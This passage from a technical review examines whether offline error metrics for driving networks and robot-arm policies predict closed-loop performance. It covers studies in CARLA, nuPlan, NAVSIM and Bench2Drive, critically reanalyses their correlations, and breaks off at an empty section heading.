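Stocco's later papers are more sceptical of offline testing than the replication was. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) write that research has shown that offline testing is inadequate for revealing failures of the whole system. They cite both versions of the original study and, oddly, the replication. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) warn that methods limited to offline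 testing often miss critical failures.

A year later, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) came closest to the missing prediction experiment, using a full-size car. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco trained a steering network for a Volkswagen Passat on a 450 m public street. They applied about 40 camera corruptions, at five strengths each, to a recorded drive of 3,840 frames and measured how much the network's steering changed from its output on the clean frames. They then took the corruptions that ran fast enough for live use and applied them to the camera image while the network drove at 20 km/h. They started with the strongest version of each corruption and tried weaker ones only if the car failed.

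This time the offline frames came from a separate drive, and the car completed its route under many of the corruptions. The rank correlation between the offline change in steering and the failure rate was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.64. This correlation is useful but much weaker than the replication's agreement rates suggest. Histogram equalisation, which adjusts the contrast of an image, changed the steering considerably on the recorded frames, but the car completed its route even when the corruption was at full strength. JPEG compression changed the steering only about half as much, yet the car oversteered and failed at the three highest strengths.

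The team also reports that none of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. This is weak evidence that the two tests disagree, because each corruption seems to have had only one run at each strength tested. Its failure rate there is therefore either 0% or 100%, and many more than five cases tie for worst. The four corruptions with the largest average effect offline all made the car fail at the three highest strengths.

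Unlike the replication, Lambertenghi and colleagues left out the last five metres of failed runs when they calculated how far the car had strayed, because they wanted to describe its driving before it lost control. They also tested a second system, which detects obstacles with laser scanners and plans a path around them. For this system, the loss of detections measured offline correlated more weakly with failures, at 0.40. They conclude that offline measurements give limited guidance about driving on the road, although their evidence comes from one vehicle on one street.

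## Whether networks with lower offline error drive better

Developers usually have several networks to test, because a single training run produces many saved versions and every change to the data or the design adds more. Simulating all of them takes too long, so developers often rank them by offline error and keep the best. This choice depends only on the order of the networks, not on the pass limit. Ul Haq and Stocco compared the two tests on only three or four networks each, which is too few to show whether ranking by offline error puts the better drivers first.

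### Forty-five networks in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to drive in the CARLA simulator. Each network received a camera frame, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output a steering angle. An automated expert that knew the exact map and the position of every other vehicle produced the training data. The networks differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras used, the number of layers, the loss function and the measures against overfitting. The team saved each network at 11 points during training, which gave almost 500 versions.

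Each version then attempted 25 trips through a town with traffic. The main results come from a town and weather that no network had trained on. The networks only steered, and the expert controlled the throttle and brake. For the offline test, the team ran each version on two hours of the expert's driving per condition and averaged the squared steering error. They then calculated the correlation between this error and the share of trips completed:

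| Frames in the offline test | Correlation with success (size) |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, ordinary expert driving | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |

Networks with lower error tended to drive better in all three cases. But a correlation of 0.39 means that offline error, the usual test at the time, accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success.

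These figures probably understate the relationship across all the networks. Codevilla and colleagues discarded the half with the worst offline scores before calculating each correlation, to focus on networks that performed well. This narrowed the range of errors, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. For example, if error and success were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.57 across all networks, the correlation within the better half would be only 0.39. The lower figure is still relevant to developers, who usually choose among good candidates, but it isn't comparable with figures from studies that kept every network.

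Chance also lowers the correlations, because a network that completes half its trips in the long run will often complete 40% or 60% of a set of 25.

### Why frames from off the expert's path help

The disturbances briefly push the expert's steering to one side, so the recording shows the car off course and the expert bringing it back. The side cameras face 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble what a forward camera would show if the car were turned to that side. In both cases, the network has to steer back to match the reference.

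The figures below show how much difference this makes. They are calculated from the lane-keeping model, not measured, using the same three networks as before, each with a 1° bias. The reference driver corrects as strongly as the first network in the table. In half of the off-centre frames, the car is 1 m left of centre and pointing 5° to the left, and in the other half its position and angle are mirrored.

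| Network's correction | Squared error, centred frames | Squared error, off-centre frames | Result when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° per metre, 0.6° per degree | 1 | 1 | Settles 0.5 m off centre |
| 0.5° per metre, 0.6° per degree | 1 | 3.25 | Settles 2 m off centre |
| None | 1 | 26 | Keeps drifting |

Only the errors on off-centre frames ranked the networks by how well they drove. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports the same effect in a network that plans a path. On test data with the car moved off its path, the version trained without such data had larger errors because it could not bring the car back.

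One of Codevilla's results fits this explanation less well. Training on side-camera frames made little difference to driving in a direct comparison, though it should help if side cameras reveal whether a network can correct its course. In the new town, a network trained on the forward camera alone completed 4% of its trips, and one trained on all three cameras completed 8%, a difference of one trip. When the training data included disturbances, the forward-camera network completed 20% and the three-camera network 4%. Each figure comes from a single network driving 25 trips, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

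A clearer, more recent example comes from comma.ai, the company that develops OpenPilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks. One learned only from recorded human driving, and the other two learned while driving in simulators built from such recordings. One simulator warps recorded images to show the view from a new position, and the other uses a world model, a network that generates the next camera image. The team measured each network's error in predicting the human's path on 1,500 held-out recordings, then tested the networks in a separate simulator, with the car starting slightly out of position.

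| How the network trained | Offline path error | Returned to a good lane position | Completed a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| In the image-warping simulator | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| In the world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

Of the three networks, the one with the lowest offline error was by far the worst driver. A developer who ranked them on recordings would have rejected the two that worked, which comma.ai later released to users. The starting positions make this a demanding test of what the recordings lack, so the gap would probably be smaller on an easy road.

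In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenPilot's network for a simulated driving competition and came third. When they left out the training samples that show the road from a displaced position, the closed-loop score fell by 0.063 from 0.907, even though the training data still included the network's own simulated drives. In another experiment, training longer on human recordings gave the lowest offline path error in its group of variants but added the most scenes in which the car left the road or caused a collision, though the change in the overall score was too small to distinguish from chance. Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far the planned path was from the human's and how well the method drove in closed loop.

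### Other ways to count the error

Because recordings with side cameras or deliberate disturbances are not always available, Codevilla and colleagues also looked for a better way to score networks on ordinary frames from a forward camera.

They expected that small errors might not matter as long as the network steers in roughly the right direction. The quantized classification error puts each angle into one of three classes, right, straight or left, using a limit σ:

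$$Q(\theta) = \begin{cases} -1 & \theta < -\sigma \\ 0 & -\sigma \le \theta < \sigma \\ 1 & \theta \ge \sigma \end{cases}$$

The score is the share of frames on which the network's class differs from the expert's:

$$\text{QCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[Q(\hat{\theta}_i) \ne Q(\theta_i)\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. As in the formula for the mean absolute error, θᵢ is the reference angle and θ̂ᵢ is the network's.

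The thresholded relative error allows larger errors when the expert steers sharply. It is the share of frames on which the error is at least a fraction α of the expert's angle:

$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i| \ge \alpha\,|\theta_i|\,\right]$$

With α set to 0.1, the network has to steer within 1° of the expert when the expert steers 10°, and within 0.1° when the expert steers 1°, which is very strict on a nearly straight road. In the more detailed comparisons below, every network failed on at least 89% of frames, so the score depends on the few frames where the network matches the expert closely.

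| Offline score, forward camera only | Correlation with success (size) |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Quantized classification error | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |

Codevilla and colleagues emphasise that their new scores correlate over 60% more strongly with driving performance than the squared error does, but most of that gain comes from not squaring the errors. The best new score's correlation is only 0.04 higher than the absolute error's. Each correlation leaves out a different half of the networks, so such a small difference is weak evidence that the new score is better. Better test frames helped more than any new formula. With side cameras, even the squared error reached a correlation of 0.77.

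The team also tried summing the errors over several consecutive frames, weighted by speed, before taking the absolute value. In such a sum, errors in opposite directions cancel and a steady bias accumulates, much as they do in the car's path. Even so, the correlation did not improve. One possible explanation is that even a perfect measure of bias on the expert's frames is a poor guide to how the network corrects its course. Weighting by speed may have made little difference because the expert drove at a constant 35 km/h except in turns.

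### Picking the best network

A correlation across a whole group of networks doesn't tell a developer which one to keep. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks in six small sets, testing each set in two towns. The networks within a set differed in a single respect, such as the amount of training data or the loss function. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the one with the lowest squared error drove best in 6.

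The relative error's advantage comes entirely from the town where the networks had trained. There it identified the best driver in all six comparisons, while the squared error did so in two. In the new town, each was right in four of six. Choosing a network at random would have been right in about five of the 12 comparisons, since the sets contain only two to four networks and some tie for first place. Some comparisons also depend on very few trips. Among the networks trained on different amounts of data, the best driver in the new town completed two of 25 trips and the runners-up completed one each.

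Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors. The first was trained with squared error on the forward camera only, and the second with absolute error on all three cameras. The first drove straight for a while but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second completed most of its trips. On the recorded frames, both often deviated from the expert's steering. Their plots look similar, and the clearest difference is one large error the first network made in a turn. Turns take up little of a drive, so such an error barely changes the average error.

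The team chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. It also fits poorly with the correlations, because squared error predicted driving worse than absolute error did, even though squaring gives extra weight to short, large errors like the one in the turn. The team does not explain this. Perhaps many of the other large errors occurred where they did no harm.

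Real recordings show the same imbalance between turns and the rest of a drive. Codevilla and colleagues compared three published networks on 1,816 dashboard videos. Each network had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Overall accuracy ranged only from 78% to 83%, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32% to 51%. Nobody drove a car with these networks, so we don't know whether accuracy in turns would have predicted their driving better than overall accuracy.

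### A harder driving test

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the comparison under more demanding conditions in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. Their networks controlled speed as well as steering and drove 36 routes, averaging 1.5 km, across several towns in CARLA. The main measure of performance was the driving score.

The team made 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that plans a path from camera images and laser scans. They varied the image-processing part of the network, trained some versions without laser scans, and saved each version every 10 passes through the training data. They also ran some versions with dropout, randomly switching off 10% to 30% of the network's units.

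Across these variants, the correlation with driving score was 0.22 for the quantized classification error and 0.56 for the thresholded relative error. The best of the earlier offline metrics tested reached 0.61. The drop from the 0.65 and 0.64 that Codevilla reported is probably larger than it looks, because those figures came from only the better half of the networks.

The new test differed in several ways that could explain this. Both scores depend only on the steering angle, while a driving score also falls when a car runs a red light or brakes too late. In the older study, the expert operated the brake, so the networks couldn't make those mistakes. The limit σ may matter too. Aich and colleagues set it to 0.5, the midpoint of their steering range, so all but sharp turns count as driving straight. A network could then steer quite badly on an ordinary bend without any frame counting as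 an error.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues suspected that networks fail mostly in situations that they find difficult or have rarely seen, and that a plain average gives these too little weight. Their uncertainty-weighted error works as follows:

1. Run the network on the same frame several times with dropout on. Each run switches off different units, so the outputs differ.
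2. Calculate the variance of these outputs, *u*. If the outputs are close together, the network is treated as certain about the frame.
3. Raise *u* to a power γ, which sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
4. Multiply the network's error on the frame by the result, and average over all frames.
5. Do the same for more than one type of error, such as the absolute and squared errors, and add the averages with weights β.

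As a formula, with *L* for the error and *t* for its type:

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(\theta_i, \hat{\theta}_i)$$

Here θ stands for any output, since the method also works for throttle and planned paths. Suppose the outputs typically vary by 0.2° on a straight road and by 2° at a junction. The variance at the junction is 100 times as large, so with γ equal to 1, an error of 1° there counts as much as 100 errors of 1° on the straight road. A weakness of the method is that it gives almost no weight to a large error if every run produces the same wrong angle.

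The uncertainty-weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score. Replacing dropout with an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks, raised the correlation to 0.80 but takes more computation.

Uncertainty could have improved the score by picking out the difficult frames or by directly identifying the worse networks, since a poor network may be uncertain everywhere. The second possibility is a concern because some of the variants also drove with dropout. A variant with 30% of its units off might both drive worse and vary more from run to run, in which case the score would partly measure the damage done by dropout.

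In another experiment, Aich and colleagues used the uncertainty values from a single network for all the variants, so each frame had the same weight for every variant. The correlation was 0.67 with values from a network after 10 passes through the training data and 0.73 after 40. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to difficult frames, and a developer could calculate those weights once and reuse them.

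### Were the weights fitted to the same networks?

Aich and colleagues call the weights β "optimized" but do not describe a separate set of networks for choosing them. If they chose β, and perhaps γ, to maximise the correlation across the same 82 variants, then 0.69 is too optimistic as an estimate for new networks, because a formula with adjustable weights will look better on the data used to adjust it than on new data.

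The effect may be small, because only a few numbers are adjusted to fit 82 variants. But the variants are not independent, since many are the same network at different stages of training or with different amounts of dropout. The advantage over earlier scores is also modest, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.61 for the best of them. Even if the variants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 would run from 0.56 to 0.79, which includes 0.61, though a direct comparison of the two scores on the same variants would be more precise than this interval suggests. Choosing the weights on half of the network designs and testing them on the other half would settle the question.

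Choosing among the 82 variants is also easier than the choice a developer usually faces, because some have 30% of their units switched off and nobody would put those on the road. Including them widens the range of driving quality, which tends to raise correlations, whereas correlations fell when Codevilla discarded the worst half.

The team then tested the idea on small vehicles, using only camera images. In an indoor test on a level floor, with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the path, the uncertainty-weighted absolute error in steering and throttle correlated best with all five driving measures. Outdoors, a larger radio-controlled car drove a longer route over uneven ground in a pedestrian plaza. The weighted error again correlated best with the success rate, but the plain absolute error correlated better with the driving score. These tests used one type of error instead of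 the fitted combination, so they are evidence for uncertainty weighting but don't test the weights β.

### Robot arms

Imitation learning is also a common way to train robot arms. A person operates the arm by remote control, and a network, usually called a policy, learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Developers can measure the policy's error on held-out demonstrations or let it attempt the task, and the two tests disagree as they do for driving networks.

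In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy on sets of 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling measured the error of 82 saved policies on 25 other demonstrations and compared it with their success in 930 real attempts.

Within each type, policies with lower offline error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between error and success ranging from −0.23 to −0.88. But error and success both improve with more demonstrations, and offline error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, offline error did not predict which ones succeeded more often.

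Between types, the order was almost completely reversed, with lower-error policies generally succeeding less often. Cowling trained one type, Diffusion Policy, both on the original demonstrations and on versions with the idle time at the start removed, so it counts as two groups here. Across the resulting five groups, each trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success rate was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut demonstrations had the lowest error, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all sizes of training set. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because Cowling measured the error over different lengths of time for different types, and errors grow with time. With five groups, a random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of producing a positive correlation at least this strong.

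The main cause of failure was that the arm never moved, which happened in 96% of attempts by the uncut version of Diffusion Policy. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this because the operator always moved the arm eventually. A policy that holds still even scores well on the frames before the first movement, where holding still is correct. When Cowling removed the idle time from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the offline error became slightly worse. Lighting also contributed, since the room was dimmer during the attempts than in the demonstrations. In brighter light, the same policies started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, up from 2 of 50. Cowling notes a similar fault in driving networks, which can learn from recordings of stationary traffic that a stopped car stays stopped.

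SmolVLA and π0.5, the only two types scored over the same length of time, had nearly equal offline errors with 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. When Cowling counted only attempts in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71% and 73%. Among SmolVLA's policies, offline error also predicted success well once the arm had started (correlation −0.81). These results come from one task on one arm, with about ten attempts for most policies.

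The reversal is not unique to that arm. *AutoEval* (2025) compared general-purpose policies on five real tasks and found that validation error misranked them. The policy with the highest error on raw actions, an open-source version of π0, succeeded in 126 of 250 attempts, more than any other policy with a published error.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make offline error a better predictor of success by counting only the moments when precision matters, such as a grasp. A vision-language model marked these moments in the videos. They also smoothed the policy's outputs as in a real attempt and allowed small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success strengthened from −0.61 for ordinary squared error to −0.87 for the new score. The new score picked the best policy, whereas the policy with the lowest ordinary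 error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower. Most of the improvement in correlation came from restricting the score to critical moments.

How well the ordinary error predicted driving performance depended on how the policies differed. It correctly ranked five versions of one policy saved at different stages of training. Among five policies trained on different amounts of data, however, those with higher error generally drove better, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and performance. Cowling also varied the amount of data but found that error fell and success rose as the number of demonstrations grew. The direction of the relationship in one set of experiments therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

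The new score still depends on demonstrations, so it would also miss an arm that never moves. To catch that fault, Cowling proposes adding an offline test that shows the policy the opening frames of a demonstration, while the arm is at rest, and checks whether its output would move the arm within a second.

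## Offline scores built to predict closed-loop driving

An offline test can score a planned path in more ways than a single steering angle. The tester can measure how far the plan lies from the path the human driver took, or simulate the plan for a few seconds and check whether the car would hit anything. Distance from the human's path has proved a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. Scores based on the simulated outcome predict it better, but how much better depends on the networks and simulator used for the comparison.

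### Displacement error

A plan is a list of positions the car should reach at set times, such as every half second for the next three seconds. The displacement error is the distance between a planned position and the place where the human-driven car actually was at that time. The average displacement error over a plan with *K* points is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left\lVert \hat{p}_j - p_j \right\rVert$$

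where p̂ⱼ is the planned position and pⱼ the human's. The final displacement error uses only the last point.

A network can score well on this measure without any information about the road or the traffic. Wang and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues showed this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), where a simple network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

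*NAVSIM* (2024) attributes this partly to the nuScenes dataset, in which about 75% of scenarios are simple straight driving. Most planners tested on nuScenes also received a direction command derived from the end of the human driver's path, which revealed part of the path they had to predict.

A network can infer more from the car's acceleration. Suppose a human driving at 10 m/s has just started braking at 2 m/s² for a pedestrian. A plan that assumes constant speed is 9 m too far ahead after three seconds, while a plan that continues the braking is almost exactly right. The network can produce the second plan without detecting the pedestrian, because the human has already reacted. When the network drives, it has to detect the pedestrian itself, because no human has started braking.

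### The reversal on nuPlan

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It gives each planner the exact map and the positions of other road users, so perception errors play no part. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared its two kinds of score, both of which run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score lets the planner drive for 15 seconds and judges collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In the results below, other vehicles react to the car.

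| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, from its own motion and the route's centre line | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without its own motion as input | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a learned correction to the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |

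Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77, so planners with better offline scores tended to drive worse. PDM-Open had the best offline score of all, although it receives no information about other vehicles.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of an open-loop score rising with no change in driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes PDM-Closed's plan only after that point. The car therefore drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with an early version of PDM-Hybrid because the competition averaged the open-loop score with two closed-loop scores.

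In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human and got a low open-loop score, although it stayed on the road throughout. PDM-Open chose the human's lane and scored well offline, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated and it left the road.

Without the centre line as input, giving PDM-Open two seconds of the car's own history raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. The open-loop score probably rose because a human driver's recent motion is a good guide to what the driver does next. The closed-loop score probably fell because a network that extrapolates its own recent motion keeps drifting once it starts to drift.

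PDM-Closed's score of 92 somewhat overstates how well it drives, because the planner chooses among candidate plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. IDM has no such advantage, but it still drove better than every learned planner in the table.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined planners with models that predict other road users' movements, and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. Driving quality also depended on whether the predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and suited the planner. In some cases, a predictor with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good or better.

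### Different inputs and the wrong goal

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why networks that score well on recordings often drive poorly. The platform of the same name lets networks trained on recordings drive in the MetaDrive simulator and can vary how often they replan. Yang and colleagues' summary attributes the gap to observation shift and objective mismatch.

Observation shift is distribution shift in the network's inputs, as when PDM-Open slid off the road. Objective mismatch means training or testing rewards something other than good driving, usually closeness to one human's path. This happened to IDM when it chose the other lane.

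The two problems have different remedies. A score can reduce the mismatch by judging where a plan would take the car, but if it uses only the recorded frames, it cannot measure how the network responds to unfamiliar views. DAgger collects frames from the network's own driving, but it leaves the mismatch in place because it still trains the network to copy an expert.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds a more mechanical reason why offline and closed-loop results differ. A plan can lie close to the human's path and still be hard for the controller to follow, because displacement error does not measure whether a car could physically move from each point to the next. The paper's method refines the plan, and it won a closed-loop driving competition.

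### Scoring the outcome of a plan

Dauner and several of the same colleagues designed NAVSIM to reduce the objective mismatch without simulating camera images. Each test case starts from a moment in a real recording:

1. The network receives recent sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction (left, straight or right). It outputs a path for the next four seconds.
2. A controller drives a simulated car along that path in steps of 0.1 seconds. The network receives no new images and cannot change its plan.
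3. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does.
4. The program calculates five subscores between 0 and 1 and combines them into the PDM score.

The formula, named after the PDM planners, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

- **NC** (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
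- **DAC** (drivable area) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever within a set time of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- **C** (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits.
- **EP** (progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover.

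Consider again the parked van with room on both sides. These scores are calculated from the formula for invented plans:

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on either side with room to spare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Creeps forward and stays behind the van | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Passes much too close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Hits a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
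| Drives into the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Displacement error ranked the crash above a safe pass on the side the human driver didn't choose. The PDM score ranks the two correctly, but it also gives a fairly high score to a car that barely moves.

The team also removed easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a plan that kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100, and the human driver scored 91. The team discarded scenes where this plan scored above 80 and those where the human scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, the plan scored 22 and the human scored 95.

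On the resulting test set of about 12,000 scenes, a network given only the car's own motion and intended direction scored 65.6, while TransFuser scored 84.0 and UniAD 83.4. Sensor data about the road therefore gave a clear advantage, which it had not done for displacement error on nuScenes. Some of that advantage comes from the filter, which removed the scenes where extrapolating the car's motion works best.

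The team ran 151 planners in nuPlan to test whether the PDM score predicts closed-loop driving. It tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement is expected, because the PDM score is a faster version of the closed-loop score and penalises largely the same things. The planners also had perfect information about the road and traffic, whereas most networks tested on NAVSIM rely on cameras, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures caused by unfamiliar images.

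Offline and closed-loop scores agreed more closely when the closed-loop drives lasted four seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if errors accumulate. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that a high score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving and recommends also testing in simulators such as CARLA.

### Adding views the recorded car never had

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues dealt with part of the observation shift by preparing off-path images in advance. They reconstructed each recorded scene in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They then rendered what the cameras would have shown from other positions.

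These positions surround the point the human driver had reached after four seconds. They are spaced 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along the road, covering the distances a car could reach by braking or accelerating. Each position also gets a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from similar human drives.

The test then has two stages. In the first, the network plans from the real images, and the program scores the plan over four seconds with an extended PDM score. Unlike in the original NAVSIM, other vehicles react to the car. In the second stage, the network plans from each of the prepared positions, and the program scores those plans in the same way. Positions near the end of the first plan count most, because the car would probably have arrived there:

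$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *s*₁ is the first-stage score, *s*₂,ᵢ is the score from position *x*ᵢ, and x̂ is the point where the first plan ended. The weights ŵᵢ sum to 1. Cao and colleagues set σ² to 0.1. If distances are in metres, a position half a metre from x̂ has 29% of the weight of a position exactly at x̂, and a position a metre away has less than 1%. The nearest one or two positions therefore largely determine the second-stage score.

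The second stage provides information about *k*, the lane-keeping model's measure of how strongly the network steers back when it is off centre. Codevilla's side cameras helped for the same reason. The prepared views are more realistic than the side cameras' views because they show the road from a different place instead of only at a different angle.

Cao and colleagues compared the new score with eight-second closed-loop drives for 83 planners in nuPlan. The score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop results, up from 0.83 with a single stage, while displacement error had almost no correlation with them. The new score needed about 13 plans from the network per scenario, compared with 80 for the closed-loop simulation. With a quarter of the prepared views, its correlation stayed above 0.85.

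The gain from 0.83 to 0.89 is less certain than you would expect from a sample of 83 planners, because they are variants of only a few designs. The team also chose σ² and how to combine the stages by looking at correlations for the same planners. The planners used maps and object positions as input, so the comparison did not test the rendered images.

A separate experiment did test them, with a camera-based version of TransFuser. It scored 62.3 on real first-stage images, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, and 44.2 on rendered views from other positions. The change of position therefore lowered the score much more than rendering did. Some of the drop probably reflects harder starting positions, since PDM-Closed, which uses no images, also did worse from them, staying within the drivable area in 98.8% of first-stage cases but only 90.6% of second-stage cases.

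Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing, but every network can then be tested on the same images. The method still does not let a network's errors build up beyond a second plan.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

A stricter check is to compare NAVSIM with a simulator that its designers did not use for validation. Bench2Drive consists of 220 short routes in CARLA, with 44 kinds of traffic situation and vehicles that react to the car. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods that had been through both tests:

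| Method | NAVSIM score | No-collision subscore | Progress subscore | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
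| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. Progress alone reaches 0.83, while the collision subscore reaches only 0.45.

Displacement error did much worse in a separate set of seven methods. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, but recalculating it from the values they list gives −0.14. Both values are too weak, since a useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

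With only eight methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and from roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision subscore's correlation. The data therefore cannot establish that progress predicts driving better than collisions do. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the collision subscore's correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues also found that several simpler formulas, including the plain sum of the drivable-area and progress subscores, reach exactly 0.90, and eight methods are too few to show which formula is best.

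SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which NAVSIM hardly penalizes. They say it leads to penalties for slow driving in Bench2Drive. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also say they used Bench2Drive's standard scoring rules, under which slow driving is reported separately and does not lower the driving score.

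Chance and differences in configuration may explain part of the fall. One model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and SafeDrive finished seven points behind Hydra-NeXt. NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses computer graphics, so a method's two results may come from separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues tried to match the configurations but say some differences may remain.

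Yang and colleagues list both scores for three more methods. AutoVLA scored 89.1 on NAVSIM and 78.8 on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO scored 90.0 and 62.0, and EvaDrive scored 94.9 and 65.0. EvaDrive matched the human driver's 94.8 on NAVSIM but would rank seventh of the combined 11 methods on Bench2Drive. Adding the three methods lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. These published results did not go through the configuration checks that Wang and colleagues made, so 0.63 is not a better estimate, but the drop shows how easily the correlation could change.

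In 2025, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* compared variants of TransFuser on longer routes in CARLA. The PDM score predicted closed-loop driving less well there than the uncertainty-weighted error did, and less well than it had in nuPlan.

### Recent rankings

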